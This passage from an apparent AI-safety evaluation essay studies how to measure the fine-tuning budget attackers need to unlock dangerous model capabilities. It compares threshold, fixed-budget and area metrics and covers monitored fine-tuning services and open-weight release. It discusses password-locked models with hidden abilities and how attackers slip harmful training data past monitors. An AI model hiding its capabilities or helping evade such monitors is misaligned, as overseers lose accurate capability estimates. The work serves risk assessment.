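Model A's run is censored, meaning that it ended, at 10,000 examples, before the model reached the cut-off of 0.70. The evaluator therefore knows only that $T > 10{,}000$ for A, but can still compare the models. B needs 2,512 examples, so A needs more than 3.9 times as many.

The same budget can be enough for a large model but not for smaller models in its family. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 brought back substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. If the larger model's score were the cut-off, the small models' runs would be censored at 29 examples.

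Averages can mislead when some runs are censored, meaning that they ended before reaching the cut-off. Suppose one seed reaches the cut-off at 2,000 examples, another at 4,000, and a third has not reached it by 10,000. Dropping the third run gives an average of 3,000, which makes the model look easier to train than it was. Entering 10,000 for the third run gives 5,333, which is only a lower bound on the average. The median is 4,000 however many examples the third run would have needed, so it is the safer figure. If two of the three runs had failed, the median would be unknown too.

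When runs fail to reach the threshold, Hansen and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for longer, or combining the runs as if the user had restarted after each failure and counting the budget used by the failed runs as well. Evaluators can also use the final score instead, but Hansen and colleagues warn that it then supports only a ranking. The vertical cut has a similar weakness at the top of the scale. If two models both answer every question correctly at the chosen budget, their scores are the same even if one needed only a hundredth of the data.

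A lower bound is still useful if it covers the budgets that matter. By the equivalence above, $T > 10{,}000$ means $S(10{,}000) < c$, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know if no plausible misuser can obtain 10,000 examples. However, the bound applies only to the recipe the evaluator used.

### Guessing the budget from short runs

When a run ends before the curve crosses the threshold, extending the curve can give a badly wrong estimate of where it would have crossed. For the invented models, a straight line through the scores at 10 and 100 examples reaches 0.60 at 316 examples for Model A and about 21,500 for Model B, which suggests that B needs 68 times as many examples as A. In the full curves, A reaches 0.60 at 10,000 examples and B at 1,000.

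The estimated budget can change greatly with more data. For a cut-off of 0.70, extending the line through Model A's results at 100 and 1,000 examples gives a budget of about 31,600 examples, while using the results at 1,000 and 10,000 gives a billion. An honest report would therefore give the budget only as "more than 10,000 examples".

Dhoka and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on real models. They worked with four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. After the deletion of layers, mathematical ability fell to between 0% and 7% of its original level. As with the password-locked models, the researchers knew how well each model had done before. They ran 21 short repair runs, or pilots, of up to 300,000 tokens each, and fitted a curve to the results for each ability. In simplified form, the recovery after $x$ relevant tokens is

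$$r(x) = r_0 + a\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right),$$

where $r_0$ is the level before repair, $a$ is the most that training can add and $\tau$ sets how slowly the gain arrives.

The forecasts for mathematics missed in both directions:

| Model | Forecast from the pilots | Result after 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | levels off at 10% of the original score | 29% |
| SmolLM2 | levels off at 4% | 34% |
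| Llama | full recovery | 58% |

Dhoka and colleagues conclude that small pilot runs can't distinguish a slow recovery from one that has stopped. This skewed their planning method, which used the pilots to divide a training budget of 1 million tokens. On Qwen and SmolLM2, where the pilots had shown little early progress in mathematics, the method gave mathematics only 4 to 12% of the tokens.

Much of the problem follows from the formula. While $x$ is small compared with $\tau$, the gain is approximately $ax/\tau$, so short runs reveal the ratio $a/\tau$ but hardly anything about $a$ alone. For example, after 300,000 tokens, a hypothetical ability with $a = 0.2$ and $\tau$ = 1 million tokens has gained 0.052, and one with $a = 1$ and $\tau$ = 5 million has gained 0.058. On a 60-question test, the size Dhoka and colleagues used for their pilots, this difference is less than half a question.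 After 10 million tokens, the gains are 0.20 and 0.86.

Short pilots may not fully explain why Qwen and SmolLM2 exceeded their forecast ceilings. Both had already done so in runs of 1 million tokens, reaching 21% and 15%, even though only a sixth of those tokens were mathematics data, less than the longest mathematics pilot had used. The other data or the larger number of training steps may have helped. The forecasts were also noisy, because each pilot used 60 questions and a single run. The study repaired small, damaged models, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to the errors in a test of a large, intact model. The difficulty of separating $a$ from $\tau$, however, applies to any curve of this shape.

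Some abilities may not follow a smooth curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. It reports that certain abilities appear suddenly and at random during training, when the model learns the attention patterns (ways of linking one part of a text to another) that the task requires. These models were trained from scratch, and fine-tuning may behave differently. But if an ability appears in a jump, the earlier scores contain little information about when the jump will come, and fitting a different curve to them cannot supply what is missing.

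OpenAI also used a fitted curve to estimate how many attempts per exercise gpt-oss would need to reach the threshold. An evaluator who publishes such an estimate should report with it the largest budget tested and the estimates from other curves that fit the same points about equally well.

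## Area under the curve

The area under the curve adds up the score over a whole range of budgets, from $b_{\min}$ to $b_{\max}$. Dividing it by the width of the range gives an average score, which is easier to read. If the axis places a budget $b$ at position $g(b)$, the average is

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{g(b_{\max}) - g(b_{\min})}\int_{b_{\min}}^{b_{\max}} S(b)\,g'(b)\,db.$$

On a linear axis, $g(b) = b$ and every extra example counts equally. On a logarithmic axis, $g(b) = \log b$ and $g'(b) = 1/b$, so the hundredth example counts ten times as much as the thousandth.

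The average $\bar S$ is also the expected score of an attacker whose budget $B$ is random and equally likely to fall anywhere along the axis between the two ends. The factor multiplying $S(b)$ is the probability density of $B$, so $\bar S = \mathbb{E}[S(B)]$. The choice of axis therefore implies a distribution of attackers' budgets, even if an evaluator chooses a logarithmic axis only to make the graph clearer. Between 10 and 10,000 examples, a logarithmic axis implies that half of attackers have fewer than 316 examples and a third have 1,000 or more. A linear axis implies that half have more than 5,005 and 90% have 1,000 or more. Neither distribution is based on evidence about real attackers.

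For the two invented models, this choice decides the ranking. The four measured budgets divide the range into three intervals, in which Model A's average scores are 0.40, 0.54 and 0.59 and Model B's are 0.175, 0.425 and 0.725. On the logarithmic axis the intervals are equally wide, so A averages 0.51 and B 0.44. On the linear axis they are 90, 900 and 9,000 examples wide. With straight lines between the points, A now averages

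$$\frac{90(0.40) + 900(0.54) + 9{,}000(0.59)}{9{,}990} \approx 0.58,$$

and B averages 0.69.

The linear averages also depend heavily on how the evaluator interpolates between the measured points. Interpolating linearly in the logarithm of the budget, as in the earlier sections, changes them to 0.59 for A and 0.74 for B. B's average rises by 0.05 with no new measurements because nine-tenths of the linear range lies between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, where nobody tested B. An evaluator who wants a linear average should test at more budgets in that interval.

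### Where the range begins and ends

Changing the ends of the range can also reverse the ranking. In the last row of this table, both models keep their final scores after 10,000 examples.

| Range (labelled examples) | A, log axis | B, log axis | A, linear axis | B, linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 10 to 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
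| 10 to 100,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

On the logarithmic axis, B ranks above A if the evaluator leaves out the smallest budget or extends the range beyond about 66,000 examples. Extending the range has this effect even if neither model improves further, because it adds attackers with large budgets, for whom B is the better choice.

A logarithmic axis can't start at zero, so somebody has to choose a lower end. Contests in automated machine learning, where programs design and train models without human help, use a compromise. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (2022) gives the formula for a run of length $T$:

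$$\text{ALC} = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\,s(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\,dt}, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{t_0 + t}.$$

ALC stands for area under the learning curve. The constant $t_0$ was 60 seconds. As $t_0$ shrinks towards zero, the area approaches the starting score, and as it grows, the area approaches the plain linear average. The contest's analysts found that changing $t_0$ changed the order of the areas, but the final ranking was robust to it. Under the same weighting, with budgets from 10 to 10,000 examples and scores linear in the logarithm of the budget, the lead passes from invented model A to invented model B when the constant is just over 100 examples.

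The contests had a reason to give early results more weight. *Meta-learning from Learning Curves Challenge* (2022) describes the aim as "any-time learning", meaning good performance whenever somebody stops the program. *AutoSpeech 2020* (2020), a report on a speech-classification contest with the same formula, says the formula gives more weight to predictions early in the curve. This suits a user who may need an answer at any moment. An evaluator who uses the formula also favours early results, and would need a reason to think attackers stop early.

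Early results can dominate the area under the curve. *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes* (2011) criticises the area measure used in a contest where programs chose which labels to buy. The first purchase was a single label and the axis was logarithmic, so the interval between the first and second purchases took up a large share of the axis. The paper calls this interval's weight "the real winner" of the contest. If 10,000 labels are available and the second purchase brings a program's total to 100, that interval makes up half the axis, and only the scores at its two ends determine its contribution to the area.

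### What the average leaves out

The area's main advantage is that it uses every measurement and needs no cut-off. Like the fixed-budget score, it always gives a number. Averaging also reduces noise. If the four scores have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the logarithmic average is about half that of a single score. The benefit is smaller on a linear axis, where the scores at 1,000 and 10,000 examples together get 95% of the weight and the score at 10 examples gets less than 0.5%.

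The area avoids choosing a cut-off by averaging over all of them. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$\bar S = \int_0^1 \Pr[S(B) \ge c]\,dc,$$

where the probability is the share of attackers whose budget brings the model to the cut-off $c$. Every cut-off counts equally, including those far too low to indicate danger. Model A scores 0.30 with 10 examples, so every attacker in the range reaches all cut-offs up to 0.30. These contribute 0.30 of A's average of 0.51. For B, the corresponding contribution is only 0.10.

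A good early score can therefore make up for never reaching the cut-off that matters. A third model that scored 0.55 at every budget would have a higher average than A or B on the logarithmic axis, even though nobody could bring it to 0.60. B would rank last, although a third of the attackers on that axis can bring it to 0.60 or higher. I think this objection is close to decisive for a threshold decision, which depends on whether attackers can reach a dangerous level, because their average score doesn't show that.

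Areas make more sense when the intermediate scores have value in themselves, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards while it learns. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys methods that use experience from one task to speed up learning on another. *Transfer between RL tasks* (2021), a set of reading notes on this research, lists five measures: total reward, which is the area under the reward curve; time to threshold, which is the learning time needed to reach a preset level; the improvement in initial performance; the improvement in final performance; and the transfer ratio, which is the total reward with transfer divided by the total without it.

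The transfer ratio depends on the length of the run. Suppose transfer gives an agent an early bonus of 50 points, and otherwise both agents earn one point per step. After 100 steps the ratio is 1.5, and after 1,000 steps it is 1.05, although the benefit of transfer is the same 50 points. The points earned during a run are at least real gains for the agent, whereas an attacker gains nothing from the scores of model versions that came before the one he finally uses.

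### Areas measured in bits

In information theory, the area under a curve of loss, rather than score, has a literal meaning. The loss on an example is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so the loss is one bit when $p$ is one-half and two bits when $p$ is one-quarter.

The prequential description length (short for "predictive sequential") comes from a simple procedure. The evaluator records the model's loss on a new example, trains the model on that example, and moves on to the next. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model has trained on it, the total is

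$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i.$$

Minimum description length (MDL) is the area under the loss curve on a linear axis of examples, because each example has a width of one.

Donoway and colleagues explain the total with a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of a model and an agreed training procedure. Only the sender has the labels. She encodes each label using the model's current predictions and sends it, and then both train their copies on it. Labels that the model predicts well need few bits. By the end, the receiver has the same trained model as the sender, and the description length is the number of bits she sent.

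The description length keeps growing with the number of examples if the labels are partly unpredictable. Whitney and colleagues therefore count only the loss above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Their surplus description length is

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(L(i) - \varepsilon,\, 0),$$

where $L(i)$ is again the expected loss after $i$ examples. If the loss falls steadily, nothing after it reaches $\varepsilon$ adds to the sum. If the data run out first, the sum so far is a lower bound.

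Donoway and colleagues define the surplus slightly differently, by subtracting the lowest loss any model of that kind could achieve. That loss is often unknown. Their own measure, the excess description length, subtracts the loss that the final model achieves on test data:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{final}}.$$

Only the first pass through the data counts towards MDL, but the final loss can come from a model trained for many passes. An evaluator can calculate EDL from ordinary training records and a test set.

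Whitney and colleagues illustrate the problem with areas by comparing two representations of the same data. One contains a copy of the answer that is sometimes wrong. The other contains the raw data, from which a learner can work out the exact rule once it has enough examples. As an invented numerical example, suppose the copy is wrong 11% of the time, which gives a loss of half a bit per example. The learner with the raw data guesses for the first 20 examples, with a loss of one bit on each, and makes no errors after that.

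| Measure, in bits | Noisy copy | Raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, 20 examples | 10 | 20 |
| Description length, 100 examples | 50 | 20 |
| Surplus above 0.1 bits, 100 examples | at least 40 | 18 |
| Excess description length, 100 examples | 0 | 20 |

After 20 examples, the noisy copy scores better on description length, even though it will never improve. The surplus shows that the copy has not reached the tolerance. The excess is zero for the copy because the learner gained nothing from training. It would also be zero for a model that was perfect from the start, so an evaluator has to report the excess together with the final score.

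The same thing happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits, with a target loss of 0.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 60 examples, the description length was lowest for a representation from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the digits and reconstruct them. With 31,936 examples, it was lowest for a network trained earlier on photographs, at 2,165 nats. The area ranked the autoencoder second, at 4,898 nats, and the raw pixels last, at 5,002, even though the pixels had reached the target loss and the autoencoder was still at 0.13.

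The surplus did not settle this comparison either. It was 1,837 nats for the pixels and more than 1,705 for the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's could be higher or lower. The number of examples needed gave a clearer comparison, at 31,936 for the pixels and more than that for the autoencoder.

Whitney and colleagues compared three layers of the language model ELMo on labelling parts of speech and found that the layers' ranking reversed completely with more data. The lowest layer had the smallest description length with 461 examples and the largest with 474,838.

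### Elicited and taught abilities

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to tell whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it. They look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If fine-tuning elicits the ability, EDL per example should fall from the start, because the first examples show the model which of its abilities to use and later ones add little. Suppose one example settles which of eight equally likely answers is right, and the model then makes no errors. Total EDL is three bits, so EDL per example is three bits after one example and 0.3 after ten.

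With teaching, EDL per example may rise first. Donoway and colleagues model a task made up of $K$ separate concepts, each of which the model learns from a single example. If knowing a concept lowers the loss on its examples by $\Delta$ bits, and $u = n/K$ is the number of examples per concept, then

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} \approx \Delta\left(\frac{1 - e^{-u}}{u} - e^{-u}\right).$$

For 100 concepts and a saving of one bit, this gives about 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, a peak of 0.30 after 179, and 0.10 after 1,000. The value rises at first because few examples repeat a concept, so each new example also makes the earlier ones more useful. It falls later because most new examples are repeats.

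*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that these patterns distinguish elicitation from teaching in real models. The tests covered several model families and sizes, and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

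Donoway and colleagues report results from a companion study in which teaching models multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL almost to zero, as it should if EDL measures something learnable.

The companion study also found that methods that train only a small number of parameters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicited abilities, and at more than one bit for taught ones. *Bits That Count* similarly reports that capacity limits predict when LoRA, a widely used method of this kind, will do worse than full fine-tuning. If an evaluator uses LoRA to save compute, a plateau in the curve may therefore come from the method's limited capacity.

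EDL also depends on the training procedure. A low learning rate can keep the loss high for longer during the first pass, which increases the area even if the final model is equally good. Donoway and colleagues recommend holding the procedure fixed when comparing models. EDL is useful for understanding why a curve rises, but its size is not a measure of danger.

### Gains from learning the format

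Fine-tuning often teaches a model how to present its answers before it improves the answers themselves. For example, a test might require "The answer is X" when the model would normally write something else. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model with separate losses for format and ability, each of which falls linearly during training.

Suppose the format adds four bits to the loss at first and this falls to zero over ten examples, while the answer adds two bits throughout because the model never learns the task. After 100 examples, the description length is 222 bits, 22 of them from the format. The final loss is two bits per example, so EDL is $222 - 200 = 22$ bits, all of which comes from learning the format.

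This can also confuse the test for teaching. Donoway and colleagues suggest in their main text that EDL per example may fall at first while the model learns the format. In their appendix calculation it rises instead. It also rises in this example, from 1.2 bits after five examples to 2.2 after ten, before dropping to 0.22 after 100. A rise is supposed to be a sign of teaching, so an evaluator could mistake a model that is learning a phrase for one learning a new ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

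The area under a score curve can understate what a model knows when the model needs examples to learn the answer format. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions however many examples it gets, but an automatic marker accepts only correctly formatted answers. With 10 examples, a quarter of its answers have the right format, and with 100 or more they all do, so its score rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and then stays there. On a logarithmic axis from 10 to 10,000 examples, its average score is 0.35, compared with 0.40 if the format had been right from the start. On a linear axis, the difference nearly disappears.

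### Measuring the area from the cut-off

One way to answer the main objection is to count only the part of the curve above the cut-off:

$$E_c = \text{average of } \max(S(b) - c,\, 0).$$

A model that never rises above the cut-off gets zero, however good its early scores. With a cut-off of 0.60, Model A gets zero and Model B gets 0.04 on the logarithmic axis or 0.11 on the linear one, so B now ranks first on both. On the logarithmic axis, B also leads with a cut-off of 0.45, by 0.10 to 0.08, but A leads with a cut-off of 0.30.

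This change removes the main advantage of the area, which is that it needs no cut-off, and gives every model that stays below the cut-off the same score of zero. It also creates a new way for one part of the curve to outweigh another. A model that scored 0.62 at every budget from 10 examples upwards would have an area above 0.60 of 0.02, half of B's on the logarithmic axis. Yet every attacker in the range could bring this model past the cut-off, while only a third could do so with B. B's area is larger because of its high scores at large budgets, but someone who set the cut-off at 0.60 presumably wanted to know how many attackers could reach it.

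Adding up the shortfall below the cut-off, as surplus description length does with loss, is no safer. On the linear axis, with straight lines between the points, the total shortfall from 0.60 is 162 for A and 196 for B, in units of score times examples. A looks closer to the cut-off, although it needs ten times as many examples to get there, because its score is only slightly below the cut-off for most of them. At a cut-off of 0.70, A has the larger shortfall, as expected, with more than 1,161 compared with 475 for B. A's total would grow by 0.10 with every further example if its score stayed at 0.60.

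## Which rule fits which threat model

Whoever sets a cut-off usually wants to know how many potential attackers could bring the model up to it. Let $B$ be the budget of an attacker picked at random. The attacker succeeds if $S(B) \ge c$. Since the two cuts through the curve agree at any single budget, this is the same as $B \ge T(c)$, so the share of attackers who succeed is

$$P(c) = \Pr[B \ge T(c)].$$

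Evaluators measure $T(c)$ by fine-tuning the model. The distribution of $B$, called the attacker budget distribution, comes from the threat model, which states who might misuse the model and with what access, resources and aim. People who study criminals, terrorists and hostile states should estimate this distribution, and they can revise their estimate without anyone repeating a test.

Two made-up distributions illustrate the formula. In the first, 90% of attackers have 100 labelled examples, 9% have 1,000 and 1% have 10,000. In the second, the number of labelled examples per attacker is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000, so $P(c) = (4 - \log_{10} T(c))/3$. The table gives the share of attackers who can bring each of the two invented models to the cut-off.

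| Cut-off | A, three groups | B, three groups | A, even spread | B, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100% | 10% | 75% | 48% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 10% | 46% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 1% | 10% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 20% |

Weighting an area by the attackers' real budgets doesn't make it a good rule for thresholds. With the three groups, the same 10% of attackers can reach a cut-off of 0.55 with either model, and Model B is more dangerous than Model A at 0.60 and 0.70. Yet the average score is 0.51 for A and 0.29 for B, which makes A look far more dangerous. In that average, 90% of the weight is on attackers with 100 examples, who score 0.50 with A and 0.25 with B. Neither score reaches 0.55, so the large gap between them doesn't affect a decision at that cut-off.

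### When one number is enough

Harm needn't begin abruptly at a cut-off. If an attacker who reaches score $s$ does harm $h(s)$, and $h$ is smooth, the expected harm per attacker is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(S(B))] = h(0) + \int_0^1 h'(c)\,P(c)\,dc.$$

Each small increase in score adds $h'(c)\,dc$ of harm for the share of attackers who reach that score. If harm jumps at some score, the jump adds its size times $P$ at that score. Each of the three summary rules is exactly right in one special case.

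If there is one attacker with a known budget $b^*$, then $P(c)$ is 1 when $S(b^*) \ge c$ and 0 otherwise, so the fixed-budget score $S(b^*)$ is enough to determine $P(c)$.

If the cut-off is firm but the attackers' budgets are unknown, the number to report is the budget to threshold, $T(c)$. Anyone who assumes a distribution of attacker budgets can use it to calculate the share of attackers who can reach the cut-off. $T(c)$ also ranks models without any such assumption. If one model has a smaller $T(c)$ than another, any budget large enough to reach the cut-off with the second model is also large enough with the first, so the first model's share is at least as large under every distribution.

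The area under the curve is the right summary when each extra point of score adds the same amount of harm. The slope $h'(c)$ is then a constant $k$, and the expected harm is $h(0)$ plus $k$ times the average score, provided the average uses the attackers' actual budgets as weights. Fraud might come close to this, if a model that succeeds with twice as many victims causes twice the loss. The constant-slope assumption fits poorly for a weapon that either works or doesn't.

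Many real cases fall in between. Suppose an attacker who reaches 0.55 does one unit of harm, and one who reaches 0.70 does $k$ units more. If budgets are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the expected harm is 0.46 for A and $0.38 + 0.20k$ for B, so B is worse once $k$ exceeds about 0.39. An evaluator can't tell whether it does from fine-tuning runs alone.

### Many attackers with small means

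Much of the concern about biological weapons is that a model might help people who couldn't otherwise make them. The threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concerns guidance that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time low-skill attackers need.

For a crowd like this, the useful comparison is between $T(c)$ and the amount of data most attackers have. At a cut-off of 0.45, everyone in the three-group example can bring A to the cut-off, but only a tenth can do so with B. A fixed-budget test at 100 examples would also show this difference, but it would miss the better-equipped minority. Neither model reaches 0.60 with 100 examples, yet 10% of attackers, or 100 in a crowd of 1,000, have enough data to bring B there.

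The number of attackers matters as well as the share. With $N$ attackers whose budgets are independent, the chance that at least one can reach the cut-off is

$$1 - (1 - P(c))^N.$$

If 1% of attackers succeed, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attackers succeeds is 63%. Where one success would be a catastrophe, the risk depends mostly on the largest budget among the attackers, so the typical attacker's budget is a poor guide to it.

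The share can also change abruptly when many attackers have similar means. At a cut-off of 0.50, Model A needs 100 examples, which every attacker in the three-group example can supply. At 0.51 it needs 133, and the share drops to 10%. Real attackers wouldn't all have budgets of exactly 100, but an evaluator should still distrust a low share when $T(c)$ is just above what most attackers have.

Attackers also face obstacles other than money and data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information may not be enough without laboratory access and dangerous materials, and says its threshold should mainly inform decisions about further risk assessment or safeguards. Multiplying $P(c)$ by the share of attackers with a laboratory is unsafe because it assumes the two are independent. Suppose 10% of attackers can bring a model to the cut-off and 10% have a laboratory. Multiplying gives 1% with both,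 but the share could be as high as 10% if the best-funded attackers are also the ones with laboratories.

Attackers also vary in skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways malicious users differ: their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing resources. A less skilled attacker uses a worse recipe and so faces a higher $T$. Suppose half of the attackers in each group need twice as many examples as the evaluator did. At 0.55, A then takes them 844 examples and B takes 1,440. Less skilled attackers with 1,000 examples can still manage A but not B, so B's share falls from 10% to 5.5% while A's stays the same.

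### One well-resourced group

The fixed-budget score was made for threat models with a single group and a known budget, such as the attacker with a seven-figure budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, gives another example in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes at length. One part of Magic's cyber threshold describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million of compute, who has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". This sets a budget but no cut-off, because the framework doesn't specify how large a chance is substantial. It also doesn't specify how much of the compute would go on fine-tuning.

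In practice the evaluator will be unsure of the group's budget. The formula for $P(c)$ still applies, but the distribution now describes the evaluator's uncertainty about one group, and $P(c)$ is the probability that this group can reach the cut-off. Suppose the group has somewhere between 2,000 and 8,000 examples, with equal odds along the logarithmic scale. The probability that it can bring B to 0.70 is

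$$\frac{\log(8{,}000/2{,}512)}{\log(8{,}000/2{,}000)} \approx 0.84.$$

Testing only at 2,000 examples would have given B a score of 0.675 and a pass.

A wealthy group may also be able to reach its goal without the model, only more slowly or at a higher price. Another part of Magic's threshold covers this case, and applies if the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of discovering new zero-days (software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) by a factor of at least ten. This compares two costs of reaching the same result, so it's a horizontal comparison like the budget to threshold.

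A ratio of this kind depends on how many times the group means to use the model, because it pays for fine-tuning only once. Suppose that finding a flaw costs $100,000 without the model and $5,000 with it, after $50,000 of fine-tuning. The first flaw then costs $55,000, more than half the original cost. Over $n$ flaws, the average cost is $5{,}000 + 50{,}000/n$ dollars, so the model crosses a "ten times cheaper" threshold only if the group means to find at least ten flaws.

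### Fine-tuning through a monitored service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The developer can monitor what customers submit and cut off their access, so an attacker may run out of time before money.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to monitoring models for misuse. A monitor can look at a user's prompts, the model's replies, and earlier conversations with that user or other users. It can then block an answer or have it rewritten.

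Applied to training data, monitoring turns a large $T(c)$ into a form of protection. Suppose the monitor flags each harmful example with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the developer closes the account at the first flag. An attacker who submits just enough examples gets through with probability

$$(1 - q)^{T(c)}.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and a cut-off of 0.55, an attacker has a 66% chance of getting the 422 examples Model A needs past the monitor, and a 49% chance with the 720 that Model B needs. The three-group distribution gave both models a share of 10%. The monitor lowers these shares to 6.6% and 4.9%, which makes A the more dangerous model. At a cut-off of 0.70, only 8% of the attackers who can obtain the 2,512 examples B needs would get through. Assuming independence can overstate the protection, because an attacker whose first example escapes the monitor has probably found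 a kind of example that it misses. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection, since an attacker with an 8% chance each time has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

The developer can't simply make the monitor stricter. Shah and colleagues point out that detection may flag harmless requests, slow the service down or cost too much. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless example in 100,000, a legitimate customer with 10,000 examples would still have about a one in ten chance of losing its account.

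For a monitored fine-tuning service, the budget should be in units the monitor can observe. When one demonstration unlocked a password-locked model, a monitor screening submitted data would have had only one example to inspect, however often training repeated it. The number of distinct examples is therefore a better axis than the number of training steps. If the service limits how much data an account can submit, the fixed-budget score at that limit, using whatever fine-tuning methods the service offers, is a sensible first test, though it doesn't cover someone who steals the weights.

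### Open weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how the model is used, and every possible attacker gains access at once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort these potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run models with ready-made tools and leave the weights unchanged. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can fully fine-tune a model, and well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the developer's own team. The framework was developed jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

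The groups also affect one another, because a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without doing any fine-tuning themselves. In the three-group example, only 1% of attackers can bring Model B to 0.70. If any of them publishes the modified model, that share rises to 100%.

The chance of publication depends on groups' motives as well as their means. Suppose ten groups can reach the cut-off and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing its version. The chance that at least one publishes is 40%, and the expected share of attackers with a dangerous model rises from 1% to about 41%. Even a good estimate of the budget distribution is of limited use, because most of the risk comes from what a few capable groups choose to do.

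The appropriate rule is therefore the best score at the largest budget any group might use. Tse and colleagues similarly ask developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, and they treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. According to the framework, however, the largest open models need a lot of compute to fine-tune and run, so the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Not everyone could run a modified version of such a model, even though it would be publicly available.

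The framework also recommends a lower threshold of released capability for open models than for closed ones. It doesn't specify how much lower, and no single reduction would work for every model. If the threshold were lowered for scores near the start of the curve, Model A would cross it first, although Model B ends much higher. A lower threshold makes sense as a fallback when a developer can't measure the curve.

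Tse and colleagues ask, too, how much a release would add to what people can already get. If the cheapest existing open model reaches the cut-off at a budget of $T_{\text{old}}$ and the new one at a smaller budget $T_{\text{new}}$, the added share is

$$\Pr[T_{\text{new}} \le B < T_{\text{old}}].$$

If budgets are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale and A is already public, releasing B adds nothing at a cut-off of 0.55 and 20 percentage points at 0.70. If B came first, releasing A would add 8 points at 0.55 and nothing at 0.70. Small additions can accumulate, as the framework warns. On the same scale, each release that cuts $T$ by about 29% adds five points, so a developer who accepts five points per release will have accepted 20 after four.

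Nobody can reverse an open release, so the order of testing and release matters. According to Z.AI's framework, outside security partners first tested GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then access widened, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations. This order leaves time to measure the elicitation curve while the developer can still change its decision about releasing the weights. However, this is Z.AI's account of its own release, and the framework doesn't give a fine-tuning budget for the tests.

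### From budget to lead time

A budget to threshold can also show how long a model will stay out of reach. If an attacker's affordable budget is $b$ today and doubles every $D$ years, it reaches $T(c)$ after

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{T(c)}{b}$$

years. With a doubling time of one year, an attacker with 500 examples reaches the 2,512 that Model B needs for 0.70 after about 2.3 years. For Model A the evaluator knows only that $T > 10{,}000$, which puts the date more than 4.3 years away. A fixed-budget score of 0.55, which is roughly what B gets with 700 examples, contains no comparable information about time.

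The lead time is fairly insensitive to errors in $T$, since a factor-of-two error moves the date by one doubling time. It is much more sensitive to the doubling time itself. B's lead shrinks to 1.2 years if budgets double every six months, and grows to 4.7 years if they double every two years.

The yearly doubling is an assumption. The AI Security Institute describes how attackers differ, but neither it nor Shah and colleagues say how fast attackers' resources grow. Both offer evidence about techniques instead. According to the institute, research suggests that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. These figures cover many kinds of elicitation and don't convert into labelled examples,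 but they suggest that $T$ can fall suddenly while attackers' budgets stay the same. A new recipe that needed only a fifth of the examples would reduce B's requirement to 502 and eliminate the whole 2.3 years at once.

Steady improvement shortens the lead as well. If $T$ halves every $H$ years while budgets double every $D$ years, the gap closes in

$$t = \frac{\log_2(T(c)/b)}{1/D + 1/H}$$

years. With both at one year, B's lead is again 1.2 years.

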